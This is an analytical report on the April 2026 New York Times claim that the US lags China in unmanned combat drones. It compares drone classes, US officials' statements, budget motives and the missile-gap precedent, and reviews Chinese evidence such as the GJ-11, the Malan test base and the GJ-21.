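# The Pentagon's conclusion that the US lags China in unmanned combat drones (April 2026)

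## What was reported in April 2026, and which aircraft it concerned

On 12 April 2026 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had looked at China's work on unmanned combat aircraft and concluded that the American program was behind. These aircraft are reusable armed drones, roughly the size of an aeroplane. Air forces have used slow, remotely piloted ones for years. The United States and China are now developing faster, jet-powered ones with more capable software, and some of these will fly alongside crewed fighters.

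Sheera Frenkel, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano wrote the article, *Mutually Automated Destruction: The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* (hereafter the April 2026 report). The comparison between American and Chinese combat drones was one part of a wider story. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose researcher Emelia Probasco contributed to the article, describes it in a 2026 notice as a study of the global race to develop AI-powered autonomous weapons.

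### The separate claims

China marked Victory Day on 3 September 2025 with a parade of new weapons in Beijing. The article opens with the parade's autonomous drones, which could fly beside fighter jets in battle, according to the course site Writing, Rhetoric, and AI (2026). *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, also lists uncrewed ground vehicles and underwater drones among the weapons displayed. People in Washington took the parade as a sign that Beijing meant to erode the American lead in technology, according to the essay.

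What US officials concluded from it is the central claim. Harici, in *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, attributes the account to three separate sources in US defense and intelligence agencies. The key words, as quoted in Torre News' *US losing AI drone race to Russia and China* (2026), are that "America's program for unmanned combat drones was lagging China's". (The Torre News text appears to come from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, so its direct quotations are worth more than its framing.)

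The claim about Russia is weaker. Officials thought Russia was "ahead in building facilities that could produce advanced drones", and that it was using the battlefield in Ukraine to test and refine them. This does not imply that Russia has better combat aircraft than the United States, or more of them. Both outlets' headlines put Russia and China together ahead of the US, and Harici describes a finding that Russian and Chinese development as a whole had overtaken American efforts, but the quoted words do not support these broader claims.

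The reporters wrote that China's dominance in manufacturing lets it make autonomous weapons at a scale the Pentagon cannot match. They also described how Beijing draws commercial technology companies and start-ups into military research and procurement. They blamed the American procurement system for relying on long-established contractors and long timelines.

Finally, Harici reports that Pentagon officials studied the parade and then called on US defense companies to speed up production, after which Anduril, a defense technology company, began building its autonomous combat aircraft in Ohio three months ahead of schedule. Harici relays this as a direct response to the Chinese aircraft in the parade, but only the timing can have been a response. The Air Force had picked Anduril's design in 2024, and Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, according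 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025).

Three anonymous officials described the Pentagon's conclusion, and they may well have done so accurately. But the published coverage mentions no written assessment, no count of aircraft and no list of what the officials compared, and a parade is weak evidence for comparing two programs. The administration was also asking for more than $13 billion in additional money for autonomous systems, and a gap with China helps justify that request. The conclusion could still be right, but outsiders can do little except check it against public evidence.

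The reporters were more careful than the headlines that followed. According to Harici, they wrote that it remains difficult to determine which country leads overall. They compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in the 1940s, but said that people knew then what an atomic bomb could do, while the military uses of AI are only beginning to become clear.

### Which drones the officials meant

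The conclusion most plausibly concerns drones that accompany fighter jets, and perhaps larger stealthy ones too, although "unmanned combat drones" could mean almost any armed aircraft without a pilot on board. The article opened with drones that accompany fighters, and the American answer it described, Anduril's aircraft, does the same job. The coverage also mentions China's Jiutian, a heavy jet drone that can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller ones, and Russia's Lancet, a small weapon that destroys itself on its target. These aircraft have very little in common, so the result of a comparison that mixes them would depend heavily on which ones it included.

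Small attack drones are the cheapest class and the most familiar from the war in Ukraine. Many are first-person-view drones, which the operator steers into the target while watching live video from a camera on the drone. The Pentagon is buying small attack drones through Drone Dominance, a program to get large numbers of them from US makers. Its request to industry did not specify a type, but in *Pentagon Launches $1B Program*, The War Zone inferred from the price that the Pentagon wanted first-person-view drones and small quadcopters. Under the plan in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the price per drone falls from $5,000 to $2,300 over four rounds of buying.

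One-way attack drones are larger and fly much further before exploding on their target. Most small attack drones also make only one trip, but the Pentagon treats the two as separate classes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in March that Drone Dominance handles the small ones, while the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), another Pentagon office, leads on the larger ones. The American example is LUCAS, in effect a slow, cheap cruise missile, which engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136. Small Wars Journal, in *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025), describes it as largely autonomous and puts its price at $35,000. Crews can launch it from a catapult, a rocket-assisted rail or a vehicle. According to Defence Industry Europe, it carries a warhead of about 18 kg for some 822 km at a cruising speed of 137 km/h.

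Long-endurance drones are reusable. The best known is the American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft that watches an area and can strike targets with missiles and guided bombs. It needs a remote crew of two, one to fly it and one to work the sensors. Estimates of its price vary widely. Task & Purpose found an Air Force figure of about $16 million from 2020, which the manufacturer confirmed, and a Congressional Research Service estimate of $28 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), gives the Air Force's range as $30 million to $50 million, depending on the sensors and weapons on board. The estimates therefore differ partly because they include different equipment.

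The April 2026 report mainly concerns collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), unmanned jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters and are often called loyal wingmen. The US Air Force wants its CCAs for air-to-air combat, ground strikes, electronic warfare and reconnaissance, at about a third of the price of a crewed fighter. They are semi-autonomous, which means they can fly and manoeuvre by themselves while a human sets the task and authorises the use of weapons. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, writes that the drone is meant to seek out enemy interceptors and air defenses and, once the pilot gives permission, engage them on its own.

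The first American batch, Increment 1, has two designs, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. The prototypes have a Y added to their designations, as in YFQ-44A. The original goal was a price of around $30 million or less per aircraft, and officials say they are beating it. Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated in *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* that the $996.5 million the Air Force requested for 2027 would buy around 40 aircraft if the price fell below $25 million each, though the request also has to cover some spare parts.

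The last class is the large stealthy unmanned combat aircraft. Most are flying wings, with no tail or separate fuselage, a shape that reflects less radar. They can carry weapons internally and are meant to reach defended targets without a crewed fighter alongside. China's GJ-11 is an example. The War Zone reports that China invests heavily in these aircraft, while the United States has none publicly in development. American projects of this kind looked promising until they disappeared from public view more than a decade ago, without any real explanation. The United States could still be developing such aircraft in secret.

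The LUCAS dimensions in the table come from Defence Industry Europe, and the Reaper's come from the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. The FQ-44A figures are estimates from the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Army Recognition gives the same figures and describes the aircraft as roughly half the size of an F-16 fighter.

| Class | Example | Size | Rough price each |
|---|---|---|---|
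| Small attack drone | First-person-view drone | Usually under 10 kg | $2,300 to $5,000 |
| One-way attack drone | LUCAS | 3 m long, 2.5 m wingspan | $35,000 |
| Long-endurance drone | MQ-9 Reaper | 11 m long, 20.1 m wingspan | $16 million to $50 million |
| CCA | FQ-44A | 6.1 m long, 5.2 m wingspan | $30 million or less |
| Large stealthy unmanned combat aircraft | GJ-11 | About 14 m wingspan (outside estimates) | Not public |

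Prices rise several hundredfold between the second row and the third. In a July 2025 memorandum that Klare quotes, US defense secretary Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and that the military should buy them as consumables. The last three rows list aircraft in the ordinary sense, and the April conclusion concerns aircraft of this kind.

### Six things "lagging" could mean

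Even within one class, a country can be behind in several different ways.

The parade may have shown fewer designs. A parade is good evidence of what a country wants others to see, but spectators cannot tell whether an airframe on a truck is a working aircraft or a mock-up, or how well it flies.

The American record looks better than the alarm over the Beijing parade would suggest when judged by the stricter test of which aircraft have flown. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A, a CCA prototype for the Air Force, on 27 August 2025, a week before the parade. Anduril announced the first flight of its YFQ-44A in October.

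A prototype that flies is still far from being in service with a unit trained to use it in war. By this measure, the US position depends almost entirely on the class of drone. The US military had approximately 185 Reapers before its war with Iran began in February 2026. Its CCAs are at a much earlier stage. The first ones had begun to leave the production lines by September, and the Air Force intends to have at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Buying the technology also does not guarantee that forces will use it. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks to wide military use.

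Factory output is a fourth measure, and the easiest to misread because totals often combine different classes of drone. In September 2026 the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 small attack drones from the winners of the second Drone Dominance competition, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Even at $5,000 apiece they would cost $300 million, about as much as 12 CCAs at $25 million each. A country could make millions of quadcopters and still struggle to build jets. In *As small attack drones become vital in warfare*, the Texas Standard quotes Senator Roger Wicker on the push for cheap attack drones. His complaint that American industry and the Pentagon were "years behind the curve in producing and employing drones" is therefore different from the one officials made in the April 2026 report.

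An autopilot keeps an aircraft flying, while mission autonomy software decides how it carries out its task, such as how to approach a target or share work with other drones. The US Air Force buys the Increment 1 aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril, and the mission autonomy from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The mission autonomy has to fit a common design that the government owns. A better airframe may therefore carry worse software, and photographs of the aircraft don't show how good its software is.

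The sixth measure is combat experience, meaning what crews and engineers learn when an enemy shoots at their drones and jams their radio links. The US has plenty of it with Reapers. It had lost at least 45 of them in the war with Iran by August 2026, and an official told the Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that some crashed after their communications links failed. But flying Reapers by remote control teaches only a limited amount about how a semi-autonomous jet will behave in a fight. US experience with one-way attack drones is recent. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran, according to Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026).

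The United States could have more armed drones in service and more hours in combat than China, and still be behind in stealthy designs or in the capacity to build large numbers quickly. The officials in the April 2026 report did not say, at least in the published coverage, which of the six measures they meant. The later sections assess each measure in turn, beginning with what other US officials have said on the record.

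## What US officials have said about the gap

Named US officials have often said the country is behind in drones, but they have nearly always meant small, cheap ones. The claim that it lags China in unmanned combat aircraft comes from three unnamed people cited in the New York Times' April 2026 report, *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*. According to the report, they were not authorized to speak publicly about military capabilities. That is a common reason for anonymity, but it leaves readers with a one-sentence conclusion and nobody to question about it.

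### Statements on the record

At a Pentagon drone exhibition in July 2025, Hegseth said, "Our adversaries collectively produce millions of cheap drones each year," according to *A drone ‘war is more silent and more deadly’* (Mutch, 2025), a commentary from Ukraine. Mutch also paraphrases him as saying the US was trailing. The quotation is about the adversaries' combined output of cheap drones and does not show that any of them has flown a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA).

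The fullest testimony came on 5 March 2026, five weeks before the April 2026 report, from Owen West, then senior adviser for Drone Dominance; Travis Metz, its program manager; and Major General Steven Marks, the director of DAWG. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), is almost entirely about what the Pentagon calls Group 1 drones, which weigh less than 20 pounds (9 kg). West said that adversaries had "surged ahead" and now made such drones by the millions. He spoke most about price, saying that the US had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for the kind of small drone its adversaries get for about $500. Metz thought Ukraine made the best small drones in the world, and did not expect American makers ever to match Chinese prices.

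The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, asked West to compare China's arsenal with America's in Group 1 and in Group 2, the next size up. West replied that he was "highly informed on Group 1" and did not describe China's Group 2 drones. Even a full answer would not have addressed the April claim, because Group 2 drones weigh at most 55 pounds (25 kg), far less than a CCA. Senator Mike Rounds made a similar distinction, saying he thought the US was behind in its use of "some types of drones" and naming the small, inexpensive ones.

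Marks, who probably knew the most about larger drones, said the least about them. He offered to use a classified session to discuss longer-range attack drones, the software inside LUCAS and undersea work. The senators may well have heard a comparison with China in that session.

West and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, appeared before a House Armed Services subcommittee in May. New Kerala's *Pentagon Overhaul*, which carries a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quotes West as saying that "we are losing on the cost exchange", meaning that the US spends more on each engagement than its enemy does, for example by firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone. West said in the same sentence that American forces were winning every engagement, and a country can lose the cost exchange even if its aircraft are better than its enemy's. Michael described a shorter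 list of priority technologies and new contracts for low-cost munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, made the most specific claim about China, which concerned spending on energy and computing for AI. The IANS report does not compare combat aircraft.

Metz gave the bluntest assessment in a July interview. Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) reports his view that the US was still in the earliest and hardest phase of building a drone industry, with output a fraction of Ukraine's. The comparison covers only small first-person-view attack drones. Ukraine is also a friendly country, so the comparison does not directly measure a gap with China or Russia.

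Michael's remarks in August had even less to do with drones. He was speaking at a Breitbart event about AI, and according to RIA Novosti's *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), he said that American military and economic superiority would be at risk if the US did not lead in AI. The Russian state agency added a background paragraph on Drone Dominance.

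| Speaker | Date | Class of drone | What the speaker compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth | July 2025 | Cheap drones | Number made each year by all adversaries |
| West | 5 March 2026 | Small attack drones | Output and price, against adversaries |
| Metz | 5 March 2026 | Small attack drones | Quality, against Ukraine; price, against China |
| Three unnamed officials | 12 April 2026 | Unmanned combat aircraft | US and Chinese programs, by no stated measure |
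| West | May 2026 | No single class | What each side spends per engagement |
| Michael | May 2026 | No single class | Nothing; he described US priorities |
| Metz | July 2026 | First-person-view attack drones | Output, against Ukraine |
| Michael | August 2026 | None (AI in general) | Possible future loss of the US lead |

Only the anonymous statement in the table compares American and Chinese combat aircraft. The others are compatible with it but add very little. West told the senators that the batteries, motors and sensors in small drones are also relevant to bigger ones, which would make weakness in one class a reason to expect weakness in the next. This may hold for Group 2, but it is a poor argument about CCAs, which have jet engines and come from different factories.

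Two other statements concern aircraft closer to the class in question. Frank Kendall is well placed to judge the CCA program because he ran the Air Force when it began. But *Former Air Force secretary dives into the future of war* (Brest, 2026), an article about his views, warns only that the US could be left behind as warfare becomes autonomous. In November, RT's *В Пентагоне отметили ослабление разведывательной беспилотной авиации в США* (2026) relayed a Pentagon finding that the American fleet of reconnaissance and strike drones had weakened and was short of aircraft. These drones are large and reusable, but a shrinking American fleet is not evidence of the size or quality of China's.

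In its December 2024 annual report on the Chinese military, nine months before the Beijing parade, the Pentagon judged the technology of China's air force, including its drones, to be close to American standards. That falls short of saying China was ahead, but it makes the Pentagon's later conclusion less surprising.

### What officials can see and readers cannot check

The best reason to take the three officials seriously is their access to secret intelligence. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals. An analyst with that material might know how many of the aircraft in the parade can fly, which factory makes them and whether a unit has begun training with them. If the officials relied on such evidence, the parade may have prompted their conclusion but been only a small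 part of the evidence for it.

The reporters wrote that Pentagon officials "concluded" that the program was lagging. That word could describe either a formal assessment that several agencies had reviewed or an opinion formed in a few offices after the parade, and the published sentence does not show which. A formal assessment would deserve much more trust, particularly if it recorded how confident the analysts were and where they disagreed.

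Three officials confirmed that the Pentagon had reached this conclusion, which is good evidence that it had. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct, because they may not have each compared the two programs. All three could have read the same briefing and repeated an error in it.

The lack of a measure is a more serious problem than the lack of names, because without a measure almost any later event could seem to confirm the conclusion and none could clearly refute it.

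### The money motive and the missile gap

An obvious objection to these claims is that the Pentagon benefits from a gap, and the sums at stake have grown since April. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by October Hegseth wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems on top of the regular 2027 request. The named witnesses also run the programs that would spend much of the money. West was an adviser in March and, by May, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. By December he was chief executive of Project Agincourt, whose leaders are setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

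West also had a political motive for making the US starting position look bad. West told the senators that "self-imposed restrictions and bureaucratic red tape" had held the country back until President Trump, Hegseth and Congress ended an "era of hesitation".

At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called even $2 billion "totally inadequate". He wanted an effort as large as the one the country made on nuclear arms "when we were behind in that area of warfare". The comparison is awkward because the United States was not behind during its best-known scare about lagging in nuclear arms.

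In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which needed money for its own missiles and bombers, tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the alarm by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 election. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, but he would not publish them. Satellite photographs then largely settled the matter. The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

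The Soviet Union did have the missile and was ahead in testing it. The mistake was to assume that because it could build hundreds, it had built them or soon would. The same mistake is possible with China, whose factories could presumably build a great many combat aircraft and whose government chose what to show in the parade. In 1960, some of the best secret evidence was reassuring, so the existence of classified information about Chinese drones is not by itself a reason to assume the worst.

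The parallel with the missile gap is limited because that gap was largely a forecast, while the officials in the April 2026 report described the present. American intelligence agencies can now photograph Chinese airfields and factories far more often than they could photograph Soviet ones in 1958. The missile gap is also a single false alarm, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong.

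More basically, a budget motive does not make a claim false. A fire chief who wants a new engine may be right that the old one is broken. What the motive changes is how much the claim is worth without other evidence. Take a reader who begins by thinking that a gap is as likely as not. Suppose that officials would report a gap nine times in ten if there was one, and six times in ten if there wasn't, because they want the money either way. Their report should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 60%. If officials with nothing to gain would report a false gap only one time in ten, the same report should raise it to 90%. (These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured how often Pentagon officials report gaps that do not exist.)

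Some of the testimony does not fit well with the idea that officials exaggerate the gap whenever doing so could bring in money. After asking where the money for larger drones would come from, Wicker gave West an opening to describe a Chinese lead in them, but West did not take it. West also said that American companies had outperformed expectations at the first Drone Dominance trials. Metz, who had run the program for most of a year, told Reuters how small American output was, which reflected poorly on the program. Officials also have reasons to play down a gap, since admitting one can embarrass the people in charge and encourage an adversary. The money motive is therefore a good reason to seek evidence from outside the Pentagon, but not to reject the April conclusion outright.

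### How a limited claim became a general one

Within two days, other outlets had merged the April 2026 report's separate judgements about China and Russia into one. Torre News, apparently reprinting RT, opened by saying that the US had fallen behind Russia and China in developing AI-powered drones. *US falls behind Russia and China in AI drone race* (Gupta, 2026), on the Indian news app Inshorts, made the same claim and referred readers to RT for more. Neither article included the reporters' statement that the overall leader is unclear.

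Torre News also changed several details, each in a way that made the American position look worse:

- It attributes to US defense sources the point that Russia uses the war in Ukraine to "test and refine" its drones. The New York Times attributed this to analysts, who were speaking of Russia's drone and autonomy programs in general.
- It presents a line about slow procurement and long-established contractors as an explanation of the drone gap. In the original, that line describes the early troubles of Project Maven, a program begun in 2017 to analyse images with AI.
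- It describes the new drones as already able to coordinate attacks without human input. US officials had said that China was *developing* systems of this kind.
- It backs up the claim with a CNN report from September 2025, in which the US Army's Major General Curt Taylor was concerned with small, inexpensive drones.

Something similar happened to the Metz interview in July. Reuters had compared American output with Ukraine's. RIA Novosti's *В США признали, что отстают от конкурентов в производстве дронов, пишут СМИ* (2026) left out Ukraine's output, including the six to seven million attack drones it expected to build in the year. It reported Metz as saying that the US was extremely far behind its "competitors", which a Russian reader would naturally take to include Russia. Komersant Ukrainian's *The Pentagon has acknowledged Ukraine’s lead* led with Ukraine's output, which suited Ukrainian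 readers and was also much closer to what Metz had said.

By then, new stories were using the April claim as background. The Russian state channel Vesti ended its item on Metz by recalling that the Pentagon had earlier said Russia was ahead in producing high-tech drones, according to Popov (2026), in *Пентагон констатировал существенное отставание США в производстве дронов*. This attributed the words of three anonymous officials to the Pentagon and turned a claim about facilities that could produce drones into one about actual production. But Zvezda's *Reuters* (2026), from the Russian defense ministry's television channel, kept the wording about production capacity, and the headline of RT's *Reuters* (2026) said only that the Pentagon had admitted difficulties in raising output.

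American and Indian outlets blur the same distinctions as Russian ones. New Kerala's *Pentagon Urges Drone Dominance as Modern Warfare Transforms* says Pentagon officials warned in March that the US had fallen behind China and that China dominates the global market. The remark about the market came from Wicker's opening statement and concerned non-military small drones. Mutch, writing for an American military audience, put the US far behind Ukraine, China and Russia in using drones on the battlefield. This is Mutch's own judgement and goes well beyond the words quoted from Hegseth.

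In October, Bloomberg reported on America's difficulty in making cheap military drones, again a different class of drone. According to *媒体：美国在作战无人机生产方面落后于俄罗斯和中国* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, a Pentagon representative said the country was starting "almost from scratch". RIA Novosti's *США отстают от России и Китая в производстве боевых дронов, пишет Bloomberg* (2026) refers to cheap drones in its summary and main headline. But the title shown in search results and shared links uses the term "combat drones", and the photograph shows an MQ-9 Reaper, an expensive drone.

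## What China has displayed and flown

Press accounts of the April 2026 report link the Pentagon's conclusion to one event, the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025. Since then, commercial satellites, Chinese state media and photographs posted online by people in China have provided much better evidence.

### The drones in the September 2025 parade

Trucks carried six large combat drones through Tiananmen Square, according to The Aviationist's *China's New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025). The first was a GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, and another resembled the Wing Loong, China's counterpart to the Reaper. The other four were new, and China has not published their designations. *China accelerates air combat modernisation* (Kadidal, 2025), an analysis for the defense intelligence company Janes, labels them CCA 1 to CCA 4. Other observers call three of them Type A, Type B and Type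 C.

| Aircraft | Estimated size | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | About 14 m wingspan, over 10 tons at take-off | Strikes on ground targets and air defenses; reconnaissance |
| Wing Loong type | Not public | Reconnaissance and strikes |
| CCA 4 (Type B) | About 18 m long, 11.7 m wingspan | Air combat |
| CCA 3 (Type A) | Shorter than CCA 4, almost 13 m wingspan | Air combat |
| CCA 1 (apparently Type C) | Smaller than CCA 3 and CCA 4 | Loyal wingman, perhaps for ground attack |
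| CCA 2 | Smaller than CCA 3 and CCA 4 | Loyal wingman |

The dimensions of the new aircraft are Kadidal's. The GJ-11's weight is an estimate by Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese military commentator, in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, and Global Times is a state newspaper.)

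Counts of the new types differ because some analysts count only the fighter-like aircraft and others count every new drone. *China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade* (Chen, in the trade publication Aviation Week) lists four new aircraft, two CCAs and two larger combat aircraft. Kadidal describes the same four, but calls them all CCAs and counts seven new types in total. The other three are probably an armed reconnaissance drone, an unmanned helicopter for ships and the GJ-21, a naval version of the GJ-11. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) includes drones of the first two kinds among the parade's debuts, and Global Times includes the GJ-21.

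China may also have left some designs out of the parade. Photographs taken in the days before it seemed to show two to four more loyal wingmen, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

The disagreement about categories matters more than the one about numbers. CCA 4 is about three times as long as the American FQ-44A and roughly the size of the J-10, a crewed Chinese fighter. The War Zone's (TWZ) *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* (2025) argues that CCA 3 and CCA 4 are too large and complex to be CCAs, which give up range, stealth and speed so that an air force can afford many of them. China unveiled four rivals to America's CCAs by Kadidal's classification but two by TWZ's, which treats the other two as unmanned fighters, a type the United States is not publicly developing.

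Both analyses treat the two big tailless drones as probably real. TWZ points to an open access panel behind one drone's landing gear and cites an analyst who said a mock-up wouldn't normally have so much internal wiring and piping. But it also notes that China has regularly paraded mock-ups.

The serial numbers on the aircraft are weaker evidence, because a unit's number is easy to paint on an aircraft, even one the unit has never flown. Kadidal matches the numbers to a drone brigade at Hotan, an air base in Xinjiang where China tests new aircraft, and concludes that the two tailless designs are likely prototypes in operational testing. TWZ found no public evidence that any unit had either design in meaningful use.

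Two days after the parade, Aita (2025) went much further in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, judging it "highly likely" that one of the smaller drones was already entering mass production. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies published the commentary, which gives Aita's own view, not the institute's. The drone had a single air intake on top of its fuselage and otherwise resembled the FH-97, a Chinese loyal wingman shown at air shows since 2021. Aita reasoned that the FH-97's maker had been developing such drones continuously, and that Major General Wu Zeke, one of the parade's organisers, had said beforehand that everything on display would be "active-duty main battle equipment".

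This argument rests mostly on Wu's statement. Taken literally, the statement would mean that the two unmanned fighters were also in service. But in November 2026, 14 months after the parade, the Chinese military expert Song Zhongping told Global Times that drones able to accompany crewed fighters in air combat as genuine wingmen were still under development.

Aita also thought China might be nearing deployment faster than the United States because the American YFQ-42A had only just begun to fly, though the date of that flight doesn't show when a Chinese drone will be ready. Aita expected China to put quantity before quality and thought it might need more time to match American technology.

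### The GJ-11 in service

The GJ-11 has the longest public record of the paraded aircraft. It appeared in Beijing's 2019 National Day parade. At the 2021 Zhuhai airshow, it was displayed with its two weapons bays open and several guided bombs in each, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). TWZ cites it as one of the best-known designs that China first paraded as a mock-up and later turned into a working weapon. Less refined versions had been flying for years before the parade.

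Commercial satellite images provided the first good sign that the GJ-11 was close to service. TWZ's *China’s Stealth Sharp Sword Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles Deployed To Operational Airbase* describes images of three GJ-11s at Shigatse, a busy military and civilian airport in Tibet, where they stayed for weeks between August and September 2025. TWZ thought this was consistent with an operational test. The images are more valuable than any official film because Beijing did not choose or edit them.

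China released an official film of the GJ-11 in November 2025, for the air force's anniversary. It showed the drone leaving its hangar, taking off and flying in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare jet (The Aviationist, *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip*, 2025). As far as TWZ knew, this was the first official imagery of any kind to show the real aircraft (*China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*). Chinese state media say the film revealed that the GJ-11 had entered service.

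More footage appeared on 9 November 2026, along with a report that the GJ-11 had carried out its first live-fire strike. Global Times relays state television's account that two operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, hit the target with the first shot. They belong to the first group of women the air force itself has trained to operate drones, and their conversion training took five months. Crews control the whole flight from a ground cabin that a transport aircraft can carry to the front. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the footage came as Beijing was promoting the GJ-11's work with J-16 and J-20 fighters.

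Zhang told state television that the GJ-11 had achieved combat capability the moment its munitions struck the target. That is a very low standard, because a hit in training does not show that the aircraft could get past radars and missiles to reach a defended target. Global Times also gives no date, range or weapon type for the strike. Still, if the report is true, the GJ-11 has hit a target with live munitions, which none of the four new drones from the 2025 parade is publicly known to have done.

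Whether the GJ-11 counts as a CCA affects the comparison with the United States. State television calls it a loyal wingman, and outside analysts often treat it as China's equivalent of a CCA. But *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV* (Satam, 2026) describes it as a relatively high-end stealth aircraft, closer to Vectis, a drone Lockheed Martin is developing, than to the cheaper Increment 1 designs. China appears to have put the GJ-11 into service, so an official who counted it as a loyal wingman could easily conclude that China was ahead. Without it, that conclusion would have to rely on aircraft that still seem to be in testing.

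### The test base at Malan

Much of this testing takes place at Malan, a secretive base in Xinjiang. TWZ's *China’s Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base* (2026) analyses a satellite image of the base taken on 26 March 2026, 17 days before the April 2026 report. The image shows two flying wings outside their hangars at the same time. One spans about 53 m, roughly the width of an American B-2 bomber. The other spans about 42 m but looks heavier, and another image from the same day shows it taxiing towards the runway. TWZ believes both had been flying for months.

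Neither is a CCA, and they may not be combat aircraft at all. TWZ considers the heavier one suited to reconnaissance but thinks it could also carry out very long-range strikes. In *China's Huge 'GJ-X' Stealth Drone Appears To Have Been Spotted*, Rogoway reports an apparent sighting in the air of a huge stealth drone that observers call the GJ-X, but says that outsiders do not know conclusively what China intends that drone for, either.

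A smaller aircraft in the March image is more relevant to the Pentagon's conclusion. It is a tailless drone the size of a light or medium fighter and looks very similar to one of the drones in the parade. It also appears in several other images of Malan from the preceding year, and TWZ describes it as very active there. An aircraft of similar shape has been photographed in flight. The resemblance makes it likely that China was flying at least one of the paraded designs, or a close relative, before the Pentagon's conclusion became public, though it does not prove that the paraded aircraft itself could fly.

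Malan also hosts exercises that mix drones with crewed aircraft. An image from late 2025 shows dozens of drones along one side of the parking area. They could be of many types, so the image can't be used to count unmanned combat aircraft.

### Drones for ships

China's navy wants to fly stealthy drones from the Sichuan, the first Type 076 amphibious assault ship. The ship's main job is to land troops, but unlike other ships of this kind, it has an electromagnetic catapult for launching planes.

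The GJ-21 is the leading candidate. Photographs from around the start of November 2025 show it in flight with its arrestor hook down, according to TWZ's *China’s New Tailless Stealth Fighters Both Appear At Secretive Test Base* (2025). The hook catches a cable on the deck to stop the aircraft. On 30 October 2026 the state news agency Xinhua announced that the GJ-21 had completed its first take-off and landing aboard the Sichuan. Its one-sentence report, *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026), attributes the news to "a navy source".

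The military released no photograph or video of the flight, as Satam (2026) points out in *China Claims GJ-21 Naval UCAV has Flown from Type 076 Sichuan LHD*. It published artwork instead, and state television used a simulated animation. A still from the animation illustrates Global Times' *Experts highlight role of automated assistance system in GJ-21 stealth drone’s takeoff* (2026). A defense ministry spokesperson, Chen Xi, confirmed the flight on the record a week later, according to Global Times' *Successful takeoff & landing of China’s GJ-21 shipborne stealth drone marks milestone* (2026).

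China's claim that the GJ-21 has launched from and landed on the Type 076 is probably true. The drone had flown with its hook down a year earlier, and the ship has the necessary equipment. Trevithick (2026), in *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076*, describes more than a year of growing signs that the navy was working up to it, but still treats it as a Chinese claim. The headline of Guo and Liu (2026), *China's GJ-21, world's first operational large armed reconnaissance stealth UAV*, goes too far in calling the drone operational. In the same article, Song expects the ship to continue compatibility tests with several types of drone, and a first successful landing is an early step in such tests.

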